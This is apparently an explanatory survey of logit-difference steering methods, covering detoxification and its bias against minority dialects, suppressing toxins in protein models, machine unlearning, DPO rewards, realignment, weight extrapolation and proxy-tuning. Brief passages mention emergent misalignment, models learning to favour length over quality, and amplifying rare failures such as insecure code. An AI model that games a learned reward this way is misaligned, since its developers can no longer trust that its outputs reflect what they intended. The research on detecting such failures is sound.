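The logit difference reflects every difference between the two sets of training text, including those unrelated to toxicity. Suppose the word "Muslim" is twice as likely under the toxic model as under the non-toxic one because abusive comments mention Muslims more often. At α = 2, the formula cuts the word's weight to a quarter, in harmless sentences as well as abusive ones.

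*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that toxicity datasets contain such correlations. It found that detoxification raised perplexity more on African-American English, and on text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on white-aligned English. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of prompts in African-American English.

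A different formula probably wouldn't solve this, because the problem also appears without any subtraction. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports tests of models trained on data with toxic text removed. The standard model, trained on unfiltered data, predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans. Filtering worsened predictions of text about Hispanic Americans the most. For DExperts, a more promising fix is to balance the subjects and dialects in the two training sets, so that their effects cancel out too.

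Automatic scores can hide the damage. Liu and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written by members of racial minorities, so a model that avoids those subjects and dialects would get a better score.

### Steering protein design away from toxins

Protein language models generate proteins one amino acid at a time, much as text models generate tokens. Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, used an anti-expert to make one of these models, ProGen2, generate fewer toxins. For each of four animal groups, they finetuned ProGen2 on proteins from that group to get a baseline model. They then trained the baseline further on the group's known toxins to get a toxin model, and combined the two:

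new scores = baseline scores + α × (baseline scores − toxin model scores)

This is the version without a separate expert, but its two models are better matched than GPT-2 and a model of toxic comments, because the toxin model started as a copy of the baseline. The formula reverses the direction of logit diff amplification, which was originally meant to exaggerate unwanted behaviour so that researchers could find it.

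For each setting, the team generated 300 proteins and kept the 200 most probable under the original ProGen2. A program called ToxDL2 then classified each protein as toxic or not, using its sequence and predicted structure.

Two other measures tested whether the proteins were still realistic. Fréchet ESM distance measures how much the generated proteins, as a set, differ from natural ones from the same animal group, so lower is better. The pLDDT score is a structure predictor's confidence in its prediction, on a scale of 0 to 100, and a low score suggests the protein may not fold properly.

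| Animal group | α | Fall in share classified as toxic (percentage points) | Change in Fréchet ESM distance | Change in pLDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastropods (snails and slugs) | 1.0 | 29.9 | −0.30 | +0.1 |
| Lepidosaurs (snakes and lizards) | 0.8 | 13.5 | −0.26 | −7.0 |
| Arachnids | 0.7 | 11.0 | −0.09 | −1.6 |
| Arthropods | 1.0 | 8.0 | +0.03 | +1.6 |

Toxicity fell in every group, and only the lepidosaur proteins showed a substantial loss of quality. That loss did not show up in the distance measure, so both quality measures are necessary. The reductions in toxicity are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose each α to give the lowest toxicity according to the same classifier. Nobody tested the proteins in a laboratory.

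Fernández Burda and colleagues also found that finetuning on proteins from one animal group raised the share of toxic proteins from almost zero to between 10% and 65%, although they hadn't set out to produce toxins. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrow flawed data makes a text model behave badly in general. But toxins made up 22% of the arthropod training data and 74% to 82% of the data for the other groups, and it is much less surprising for a model to reproduce the mix in its training data than to start behaving badly in general.

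#### The comparison with activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal state (its activations) instead of its output scores. The team averaged ProGen2's activations separately over toxic and non-toxic proteins, and used the difference between the averages as a toxicity vector. Adding this vector should make the generated proteins more toxic, and removing it should make them less so.

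When the team intervened at every layer, both adding and removing the vector sharply reduced toxicity, but also made the proteins less like natural ones and less likely to fold. The interventions probably damaged the model, so that it produced broken proteins that the classifier didn't recognize as toxins. Adding and removing the vector had the expected opposite effects only in the last layers. A more elaborate version, which first shifts the activations towards the non-toxic average, didn't give reliable control either. A simple classifier could tell toxic from non-toxic proteins by their activations, so the problem wasn't that the model lacked the information.

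The logit method had two advantages over the vector, though. It used a whole model finetuned on toxins, and it calculated a new difference for every amino acid, whereas the vector was a fixed average. It also required running two models. A closer comparison would derive the vector from the toxin model as well.

The logit method also requires someone to create and keep a model that is good at designing toxins. The team withheld theirs and suggested that providers keep such models internal and give users only the steered output.

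### Subtracting what a model should forget

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records or a copyrighted book. Retraining without the data is the reliable way, but it takes too much compute for large models. A common shortcut is gradient ascent, which finetunes the model to predict the unwanted text badly. There is no limit to how badly a model can predict, so too much gradient ascent ruins the model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that was supposed to forget Isaac Newton but repeated the word "Christmas" when asked about Aristotle.

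Their alternative, unlearning from logit difference (ULD), trains an assistant model to do the opposite of forgetting. The assistant memorises the unwanted documents and learns to give every token the same probability on other text. The method then uses the assistant as an anti-expert:

new scores = target scores − α × assistant scores

On a question about Newton, the assistant gives the correct answer a high score, so the subtraction makes that answer less likely. On a question about Aristotle, the assistant should give all tokens the same score, so the subtraction changes nothing. The assistant reuses the first 8 of the target's 32 layers and adds a small number of weights, which are the only ones trained.

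Ji and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. Since no real text mentions these authors, researchers can train a comparison model without any data on the ones the target should forget. The forget quality score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. When the task was to forget 20 authors, ULD scored 0.48 and kept the target's general utility score of 0.62. The best competing method scored 0.29 and lowered utility to 0.53.

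ULD still did some damage that the utility score doesn't show. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about the other 180 authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9. The method also depended on training the assistant with paraphrased and deliberately altered versions of the facts. Without them, forget quality fell to 0.0000001.

In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a small model trained to forget as the expert and its original version as the anti-expert. They steered a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter ones. With gradient ascent as the training method, the large model's overlap with correct answers about 10 unwanted authors fell from 95.6 to 38.6, close to the 38.9 of a model retrained without them. But it also fell from 96.3 to 41.0 for the 190 authors the model was supposed to remember.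 The method preserved more knowledge of real authors, scoring 75.0, compared with 52.3 for finetuning the large model directly.

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) uses the full DExperts arrangement, with an expert finetuned on the data to keep and an anti-expert finetuned on the data to forget. If the anti-expert were the target model itself and the expert were a copy retrained without the unwanted data, the target's scores would cancel out at α = 1, leaving exactly the retrained copy's predictions. A pair of small models approximates this if the unwanted data changes small and large models in similar ways.

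The approximation was good on a benchmark of news articles. A 13-billion-parameter model steered by two 7-billion-parameter models scored 36.4 on questions about the unwanted articles and 43.9 on questions about the others, while a retrained model scored 38.1 and 46.2. However, the expert should come from a model that has never seen the unwanted data. Suriyakumar and colleagues couldn't obtain such a model for the benchmark's other task, which was to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, so they skipped it.

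### Whether the knowledge is gone

All three methods leave the target's weights unchanged, so the knowledge remains and the original answers return when the subtraction stops. Huang and colleagues give the example of an invented author who writes about geology. At α = 1, the strength used in training, the model wrongly answered that she writes mythology. At α = 0.5 and α = 0.2 it gave the correct answer again, and above 1 it produced gibberish.

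*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a fact has been erased inside a model. Researchers copy the unlearned model's internal states into the original model and check whether the original can still recover the fact from them. A score of 1 means the fact is as absent as in a model never trained on it, and 0 means it is fully intact. Logit-difference methods leave the target model's internal states unchanged for any given text, so the target would score 0.

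ULD and *UCD* add a second copy of the unwanted knowledge, because they train the anti-expert on it. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to comply with a legal request to erase personal data, and Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their method as permanent deletion. The methods are also unsuitable for models with public weights, since users could leave out the subtraction. A company that keeps the weights private could still use the methods to block certain answers, provided that the suppression proves reliable in use.

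The evidence on that is discouraging. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ULD and 19 other published unlearning methods on agents, which are models that can use tools before answering. They trained the models on invented personal details and counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, tool calls and a summary requested afterwards. Their overall score has a maximum of 1 and penalises methods that break the agent or make it forget other people's details.

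With ULD, the agents based on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped working properly. Before treatment, the Mistral agent was reliable, but the Llama agent already failed on about half the queries. On Qwen3.5-9B, ULD scored 0.347, compared with 0.231 without treatment and 0.743 for the best of the 20 methods. Yu and colleagues found no method that demonstrably removed the secrets.

The breakdowns may happen because an agent's transcript, which has a fixed format for thoughts and tool calls, doesn't resemble either the documents to forget or the ones to keep. The assistant's training doesn't ensure that its predictions are flat on such text, so subtracting them could disrupt the format. Yu and colleagues didn't retrain the methods for agents, so their results don't contradict the earlier ones on ordinary questions.

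They also tried ULD when the secret was in a document the agent could look up, which the assistant's training had not covered. With Mistral, the leak rate fell from 0.45 to 0.27 for free-text documents but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for structured records. With Qwen, it rose for both.

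## What the difference optimises and how its strength is set

Researchers mostly choose the strength α by trial and error. Its meaning is more definite when the two models are a finetuned model and the model it started from. The difference then acts as a reward, and α sets how far the text may depart from the starting model to increase that reward.

### The difference as a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to write responses that earn a high reward, a score meant to reflect what people prefer. The score is only accurate for text similar to what the starting model writes, so developers also penalise the model for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express the goal as maximising

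average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities here are those of complete responses to a prompt, not of single tokens.

This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward, then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

ideal probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

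Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(ideal probability ÷ starting probability) + β × log Z

To check that no other distribution does better, substitute this expression for the reward in the original goal. The starting probabilities cancel, and the goal becomes

β × log Z − β × KL divergence from the ideal distribution

Z depends on the prompt but not on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative. The maximum therefore occurs when the divergence is zero, meaning the new model matches the ideal distribution.

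Steering relies on the formula for the reward. If training reached its optimum, a response's reward is β times (the finetuned model's log-probability minus the starting model's), plus a constant. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the responses rank. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so adding up the token-level differences and multiplying by β gives the response's reward, up to that constant.

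Rafailov and colleagues used this result to simplify training by removing the need for a separate reward model. In their method, DPO, people choose the better of two responses, and training raises the preferred response's log-probability difference relative to the other's.

Conversely, any finetuned model, however its developers trained it, is exactly optimal for a reward equal to β times the log-probability difference. This implicit reward reflects what the model learned in training, which may not be what the developers intended. For instance, if people tended to prefer longer responses, the implicit reward probably favours length, and raising α will strengthen that preference.

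The same solution applies to a single token under the general steering formula. Multiplying the target's probabilities by (expert ÷ anti-expert)^α gives the distribution that maximises

average logit difference − (1 ÷ α) × KL divergence from the target

So α is the reciprocal of a penalty for departing from the target model, even if the expert and anti-expert learned from toxic comments or film reviews without reinforcement learning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses this interpretation for a target model outside the pair that supplies the difference.

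### Changing the penalty after training

Choosing β normally means training a separate model for each candidate value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that one finetuned model is enough in principle. Dividing the penalty by α raises the exponential of the reward to the power α, and the exponential is proportional to the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The ideal model for penalty β ÷ α is therefore

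new probability ∝ starting probability × (finetuned probability ÷ starting probability)^α

At α = 0 this is the starting model, and at α = 1 it is the finetuned one. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and α = 2 corresponds to half the training penalty. In some papers the difference is added to the finetuned model instead of the starting model, which makes α one lower for the same distribution, so α = 1 in those papers is α = 2 here.

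Decoding-time realignment applies this formula to each token in turn. Liu and colleagues compared it with models they had retrained at each penalty. In a toy task, a small model learned to write summaries within a fixed range of lengths. The realigned and retrained models produced similar spreads of lengths at every α.

A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences. The original penalty was β = 0.1, and the team tried six values of α from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, another language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates against the starting model, even for α above 1. Both sets of results indicated that the original penalty was too strong.

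A second measure counted how often a model gave the human-preferred summary of a pair the higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, realigned and retrained models agreed closely at low α, but the gap grew as α increased. Realignment is therefore a good way to find a promising penalty, but similar win rates don't show that it has reproduced the retrained model's probabilities.

Varying α for Zephyr-7B, a chat model, suggested that doubling the penalty would only slightly lower its score on a conversation benchmark. When Liu and colleagues retrained the model with the doubled penalty, it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. The retrained model also kept more of the starting model's ability at maths, which the original finetuning had weakened.

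### Whole responses and single tokens

The exact result concerns complete responses, whereas the decoding methods rescale at every token, and this can change which responses they favour.

Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A or B. Both the starting and finetuned models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the starting model gives the two possible endings 0.5 each, while the finetuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After B, both models give the same probabilities. The table applies α = 2 to the starting model.

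| Response | Starting model | Finetuned model | Starting × ratio² | Whole-response scaling | Token-by-token scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, favoured ending | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| A, other ending | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| B, any ending | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.379 | 0.500 |

Dividing the fourth column by its sum, 1.32, gives the whole-response probabilities. A comes first with a probability of 0.62. Token-by-token scaling leaves that probability at 0.50, because the models agree about the first token and doubling a difference of zero changes nothing.

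Whole-response scaling favours A because of the endings that can follow it. At the original penalty, the good ending after A and the risk of the bad one balance out, so A is no better than B. Halving the penalty makes the good ending follow A about 99% of the time, so A becomes the better choice. Token-by-token scaling also makes the good ending more likely once A has appeared, but it doesn't raise the probability of A itself to reflect this.

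Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the exact relation between the two:

whole-response probability = token-by-token probability × product of the per-token totals ÷ overall total

A per-token total is the sum by which the method divides one token's probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example, it is 1.64 after A and 1 everywhere else, so the probability of A becomes 0.5 × 1.64 ÷ 1.32, or 0.62. At α = 0 and α = 1, every total is 1 and the two kinds of scaling agree. When α is above 1, the totals grow with α and with how much the models disagree at that point. Token-by-token scaling therefore gives too little weight to openings that lead to large disagreements, and this error grows as α rises.

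Ordinary temperature has the same problem. In an example from *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one possible first token leads to a single completion with probability 0.4, and another leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses favours the first token, by 0.16 to 0.12. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the two tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the second by 0.36 to 0.16. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a correction that weights partly written responses as it samples them, so that the results follow the whole-response distribution.

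It is less clear that steering methods need such a correction. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap by finetuning copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on a simple reward such as formality or vocabulary diversity. They combined the differences of two, four or eight of these models, then compared the result with a model trained directly on the combined reward. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence from the directly trained model as a share of the starting model's divergence, so 0 would be a perfect match.

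| Models combined | Strength | Gap between the two kinds of scaling (nats per response) | Distance from trained model, token by token | Distance from trained model, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

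The whole-response version was further from the trained model in all six settings, and its average reward was almost the same. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so following the theory more exactly doesn't necessarily predict the trained model better. But the test covered only 16 prompts and responses of up to 96 tokens. The gap builds up from token to token, so it could matter more for long chains of reasoning.

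### Why behaviour doesn't change in proportion to α

Within a single prediction, α has a simple effect. The log-odds of two tokens are the logarithm of one's probability divided by the other's. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that they change linearly with α:

log-odds at α = starting log-odds + α × (first token's logit difference − second token's logit difference)

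The per-token total divides both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. In the example above, the odds of the favoured ending after A are 1 to 1 in the starting model and 9 to 1 in the finetuned one. Each further unit of α multiplies the odds by 9, giving 81 to 1 at α = 2 and 729 to 1 at α = 3. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.988 and 0.999. The log-odds rise by the same amount each time, but the probability rises by less and less as it approaches 1.

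With more than two tokens, a token's probability can rise and then fall as α increases. In the first section's three-token example, token B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.58 at α = 2, then falls to 0.55 at α = 3 and 0.14 at α = 10, as probability shifts to token C, which has a higher expert-to-anti-expert ratio.

A behaviour such as refusing a request is even more complicated, because it covers many possible responses, each with many tokens, and some of these responses gain probability faster than others. Each changed token also alters the context for the next prediction, where the two models may differ more or less than before. Reichherzer and colleagues nevertheless found ranges of α over which the logarithm of a coding model's failure rate rose roughly linearly before levelling off. They treat this as an observation about their models, not a consequence of the linear log-odds, and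 the range varied between finetunes.

#### The same α for different pairs of models

One unit of α is the distance between the two models, so its size varies from pair to pair. Suppose two developers use the same reward and starting model, but one sets β to 0.1 and the other to 0.05. If both reach the ideal solution, α = 2 with the first developer's model gives the same distribution as α = 1 with the second's.

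The effect of α also depends on the amount of training. When Reichherzer and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same kind of finetuning, the failure rate of later checkpoints responded more strongly to α. Finetuning towards insecure code also produced larger logit differences than finetuning towards secure code after the same number of training steps. The same α can therefore be mild for one pair of models and extreme for another, so comparing finetunes requires a different scale, such as KL divergence.

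#### Loss of coherence at high α

Raising α weakens the penalty that keeps the text close to what the starting model would write, and much of the text's fluency comes from that model.

Large values of α also magnify errors. If the two models' log-probabilities for a token differ by 0.5 by chance, the error multiplies the token's weight by 1.6 at α = 1 and by 148 at α = 10. Such errors are probably common for tokens that the model almost never produced during training, because training had few chances to correct them. Once an odd token appears, both models are continuing text unlike what they normally see, so their next predictions are likely to be less reliable too.

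Liu and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong at high α. In the first, they asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. The starting model gave instructions, the finetuned model warned against it, and at α = 10 the response was still a refusal but ran words together. In the second, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into natural prose without adding claims. At α close to 0 it made up claims, at α = 2 it did the task well, and at α = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters.

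The copying is a problem with the reward, since copied arguments contain no invented claims. A plausibility threshold could filter out many of the stray characters but not stop the copying, because the copied words are plausible.

### Extrapolating weights instead of predictions

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be subtracted much as its predictions can. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a method that subtracts a starting model's weights from those of its finetuned version, then adds or subtracts the result to strengthen, combine or remove abilities. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

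If finetuning changes the weights only slightly, the two approaches should give similar results, because small weight changes shift the logits roughly in proportion. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where most weights and token log-probabilities changed almost linearly during training. When a layer's weights and inputs both change, their product also contains a nonlinear term, but it was very small in the layer they examined.

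A straight path also suggests interpreting α above 1 as a forecast of what further training would do. Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* and found that the extrapolated predictions were closer to those of later checkpoints than the current model's predictions were.

#### Amplified length and mismatched models

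Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied weight extrapolation to twelve open chat models. Their method, ExPO, takes a model trained on human preferences and moves its weights further in the direction that training moved them, by 10% to 50% of the original change. This raised all twelve models' scores by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points on a benchmark that compares their answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length.

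In a controlled experiment, extrapolation improved a model trained on only 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all of it. With 40% of the data, however, even a small extrapolation made responses much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Zheng and colleagues think the model had learned that longer responses tend to win. If so, its implicit reward included something its developers didn't want.

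The choice of models matters more when extrapolating weights than when combining predictions. Extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version made responses worse, and extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models with different base models caused a collapse. Weights at the same position in two separately trained networks can have unrelated roles, so subtracting one from the other may be meaningless. Predictions are easier to compare because each logit belongs to a known token. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even for related models, combined weight changes can interact in ways that simple addition doesn't predict.

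#### Which works better

The evidence is mixed on whether combining weights or logits works better. Liu and colleagues found that a version of realignment that combined weights scored worse on Zephyr-7B's conversation benchmark than one that combined logits. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated from the first 15% to 20% of a reinforcement learning run and found that combining weights gave higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than combining logits.

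| Model | Before training | Logits extrapolated | Weights extrapolated | Full training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

Both methods recovered much of the benefit of full training with a fraction of the compute, but extrapolating weights worked better for all three models. Keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix improved the results a little more, to 71.6, 85.6 and 87.4. Wei and colleagues attribute this to removing training noise, which extrapolation would otherwise magnify.

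Logit extrapolation did better in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where it raised the average score on three maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark to 0.467, from 0.448 with ordinary reinforcement learning. They didn't compare it directly with weight extrapolation on the same benchmarks, so this doesn't contradict the table. The distance extrapolated may also matter, because reaching the end of a run from its first 15% takes an α of nearly 7, which could greatly magnify errors.

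Weight extrapolation also has limits. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as they extrapolated further. When they extrapolated from the first 300 training steps, accuracy peaked at the equivalent of about step 900, or α = 3. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding models. Moving the weights beyond those of the trained models continued the trade-off between correct and efficient programs, but extreme settings caused formatting errors, and the usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one.

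*EpiCoDe* (2025) combines the two methods by extrapolating a finetuned model's weights and then contrasting the resulting model's predictions with those of the original finetuned model.

For a single model whose weights are available, weight extrapolation takes less compute to run and, on current evidence, is the better choice for extending reasoning training. It doesn't work when only the predictions are accessible, or when the change has to be transferred to a model of a different size, whose weights don't correspond to the original's.

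## Transferring finetuning from a small model to a large one

The change that finetuning makes to a small model's predictions can be applied to a larger model's predictions, even though the change in weights can't be transferred between models of different sizes. Proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this to give a large model the benefit of finetuning without training it. The method is meant for models that are too expensive to train or whose weights are private. How much of the benefit carries over depends heavily on what the small model learned from finetuning.

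### How proxy-tuning works

1. Finetune a small base model, or download a finetuned version of one. The finetuned model is the expert and the original is the anti-expert.
2. Give the prompt to the large base model, the expert and the anti-expert, each in the format it expects. A chat model's prompt includes markers around the user's message, while a base model's is plain text.
3. Generate the text with the common formula, adding the logit difference between the expert and the anti-expert to the large model's scores at every token.

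For example, one test question is about who really caused 9/11. The untuned models give some weight to "Bush", the start of a conspiracy-theory answer. Finetuning makes the small model favour the truthful answer, and adding the logit difference shifts the large model towards "terror", the start of "terrorists".

The main experiments used α = 1, which allows both readings from the first section. Suppose that, relative to the same rival token, a token scores 2 under the large base model, 4 under the small finetuned model and 1 under the small base model. The first reading adds the effect of finetuning to the large base model's score, giving 2 + (4 − 1) = 5. The second adds the effect of size to the small finetuned model's score, giving 4 + (2 − 1) = 5. At any other α, only the first reading holds, because the small finetuned model's score no longer has a weight of 1.

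Both readings rely on the assumption that finetuning changes scores by the same amount at both model sizes. If finetuning the large model directly would have raised this token's score by only 1, the correct score would be 3, and both readings would overshoot it by 2.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to flow models, which generate samples by gradually transforming random noise. It also points out that the ratio between the two small models' probabilities is informative only for outputs that both could plausibly produce. For other outputs, the ratio reflects how the two networks happen to behave on unfamiliar input. The same concern applies to text, since a large model may write something that neither small model would.

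### Results with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Meta's Llama 2 models, which come in base and chat versions. They used the 7-billion-parameter pair to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models, then compared the results with Meta's chat models of those sizes. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's response to that of an older OpenAI model. ToxiGen measures how often a model continues a list of hateful statements with another toxic one, so lower scores are better.

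| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
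| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models (the rounded scores in the table give 87%). It almost matched direct tuning at following instructions and avoiding toxic text, but closed only about half the gap in maths.

The average also overstates the transfer, because the small chat model does well on these tests by itself. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes 76% of the gap. It closes 100% on ToxiGen and 91% on AlpacaFarm, where an untuned model scores badly mainly because it doesn't respond to the request. A stricter test measures how far adding the 70B model moves the score from the small chat model's towards the large chat model's. Adding it covers 9 of the 29 points between them on GSM8K and 3 of the 12 on multiple-choice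 TruthfulQA.

Still, the combination beat the small chat model on every test where there was room to improve, and it produced fluent text. When asked how much Janet earns from selling her ducks' eggs, the untuned 13B model answered "$16", while the proxy-tuned version worked through the problem and correctly answered $18.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned one, and was almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge by changing its weights, which steering leaves unchanged. This is plausible, but Meta's chat models also got slightly worse on this test as they got larger, from 81.3 at 7B to 79.6 at 70B, so the directly tuned 70B model was not a strong baseline.

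The chat models, unlike the untuned models, also received a system prompt telling them to be honest and not to share false information. On TruthfulQA, the logit difference therefore includes the effect of that instruction as well as the effect of finetuning.

As α increased from 0.2 to 2 on this test, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

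### Code, trivia and maths experts

More specialised experts gave mixed results. For code, the expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on a large amount of code. For trivia and maths, Liu and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on each benchmark's training questions. The code scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | 7B expert alone | 13B proxy-tuned | 13B directly tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned |
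|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (Python problems from Stack Overflow) | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| TriviaQA | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

Proxy-tuning improved on the untuned large models at code, but in three of the four comparisons it did worse than the 7B code expert alone. On DS-1000, adding the 13B model to the expert lowered the score by 11 points.

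The second reading of the formula helps explain this. The large base model contributes whatever it learned from general text that the small base model didn't, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this is of little use to a model already specialised in code. But for trivia, a larger base model has learned more of the answers, and the proxy-tuned 70B model scored within half a point of a directly tuned one.

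The choice of expert mattered a lot for maths. The proxy-tuned 70B model scored 53.9 on GSM8K with the maths expert but only 32.0 with the chat model. With the maths expert, more than 99.7% of its solutions also followed the training data's unusual format of giving the final answer after four hash symbols, which only the expert had learned. The logit difference can therefore make a token the top choice even when the large model assigns it a very low probability.

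### Steering GPT-3.5 with five visible probabilities

To test proxy-tuning on a model whose weights were private, Liu and colleagues tried to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of current events. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens, and it couldn't continue a partly written response. These limits ruled out generating text, so the team used multiple-choice news questions from June 2022 to December 2023, which required probabilities only for the tokens A, B, C and D.

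The expert was Llama 2 7B after further training on news articles, and the anti-expert was the original Llama 2 7B. The training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the two models' predictions to GPT-3.5's log-probabilities raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The gain is statistically significant and shows that two models much weaker than the target can still improve it. But the test favored the method, because the team had found the training articles by searching for the test questions. An expert trained on general news would probably have helped less.

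### Transferring long reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, trying different approaches, checking results and correcting mistakes. Training a large model to do this is expensive. This behavior is also harder to transfer than politeness or format, because the steering has to keep the reasoning on track for thousands of tokens.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (July 2025) introduced ThinkLogit, which applies the proxy-tuning formula to this problem. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter model finetuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert was the same model before that finetuning. The last column shows results for a 32B model finetuned directly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

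| Test | 1.5B expert alone | 32B untuned | 32B with ThinkLogit | 32B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

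The steered model beat both the expert and the target on all six tests, though only barely on AIME 2025. On average it closed 30% of the gap to the directly tuned model. On one question about a polynomial, the expert answered 100 and the target answered 55, but the steered model found several of its own mistakes and got the correct answer, 15.

Longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Inserting "Wait" whenever the target was about to stop and putting an example of long reasoning in the prompt both made responses longer, but accuracy was generally lower than with ThinkLogit. The steered model still made characteristic errors, such as inventing a contradiction in sound reasoning or failing to abandon a wrong assumption.

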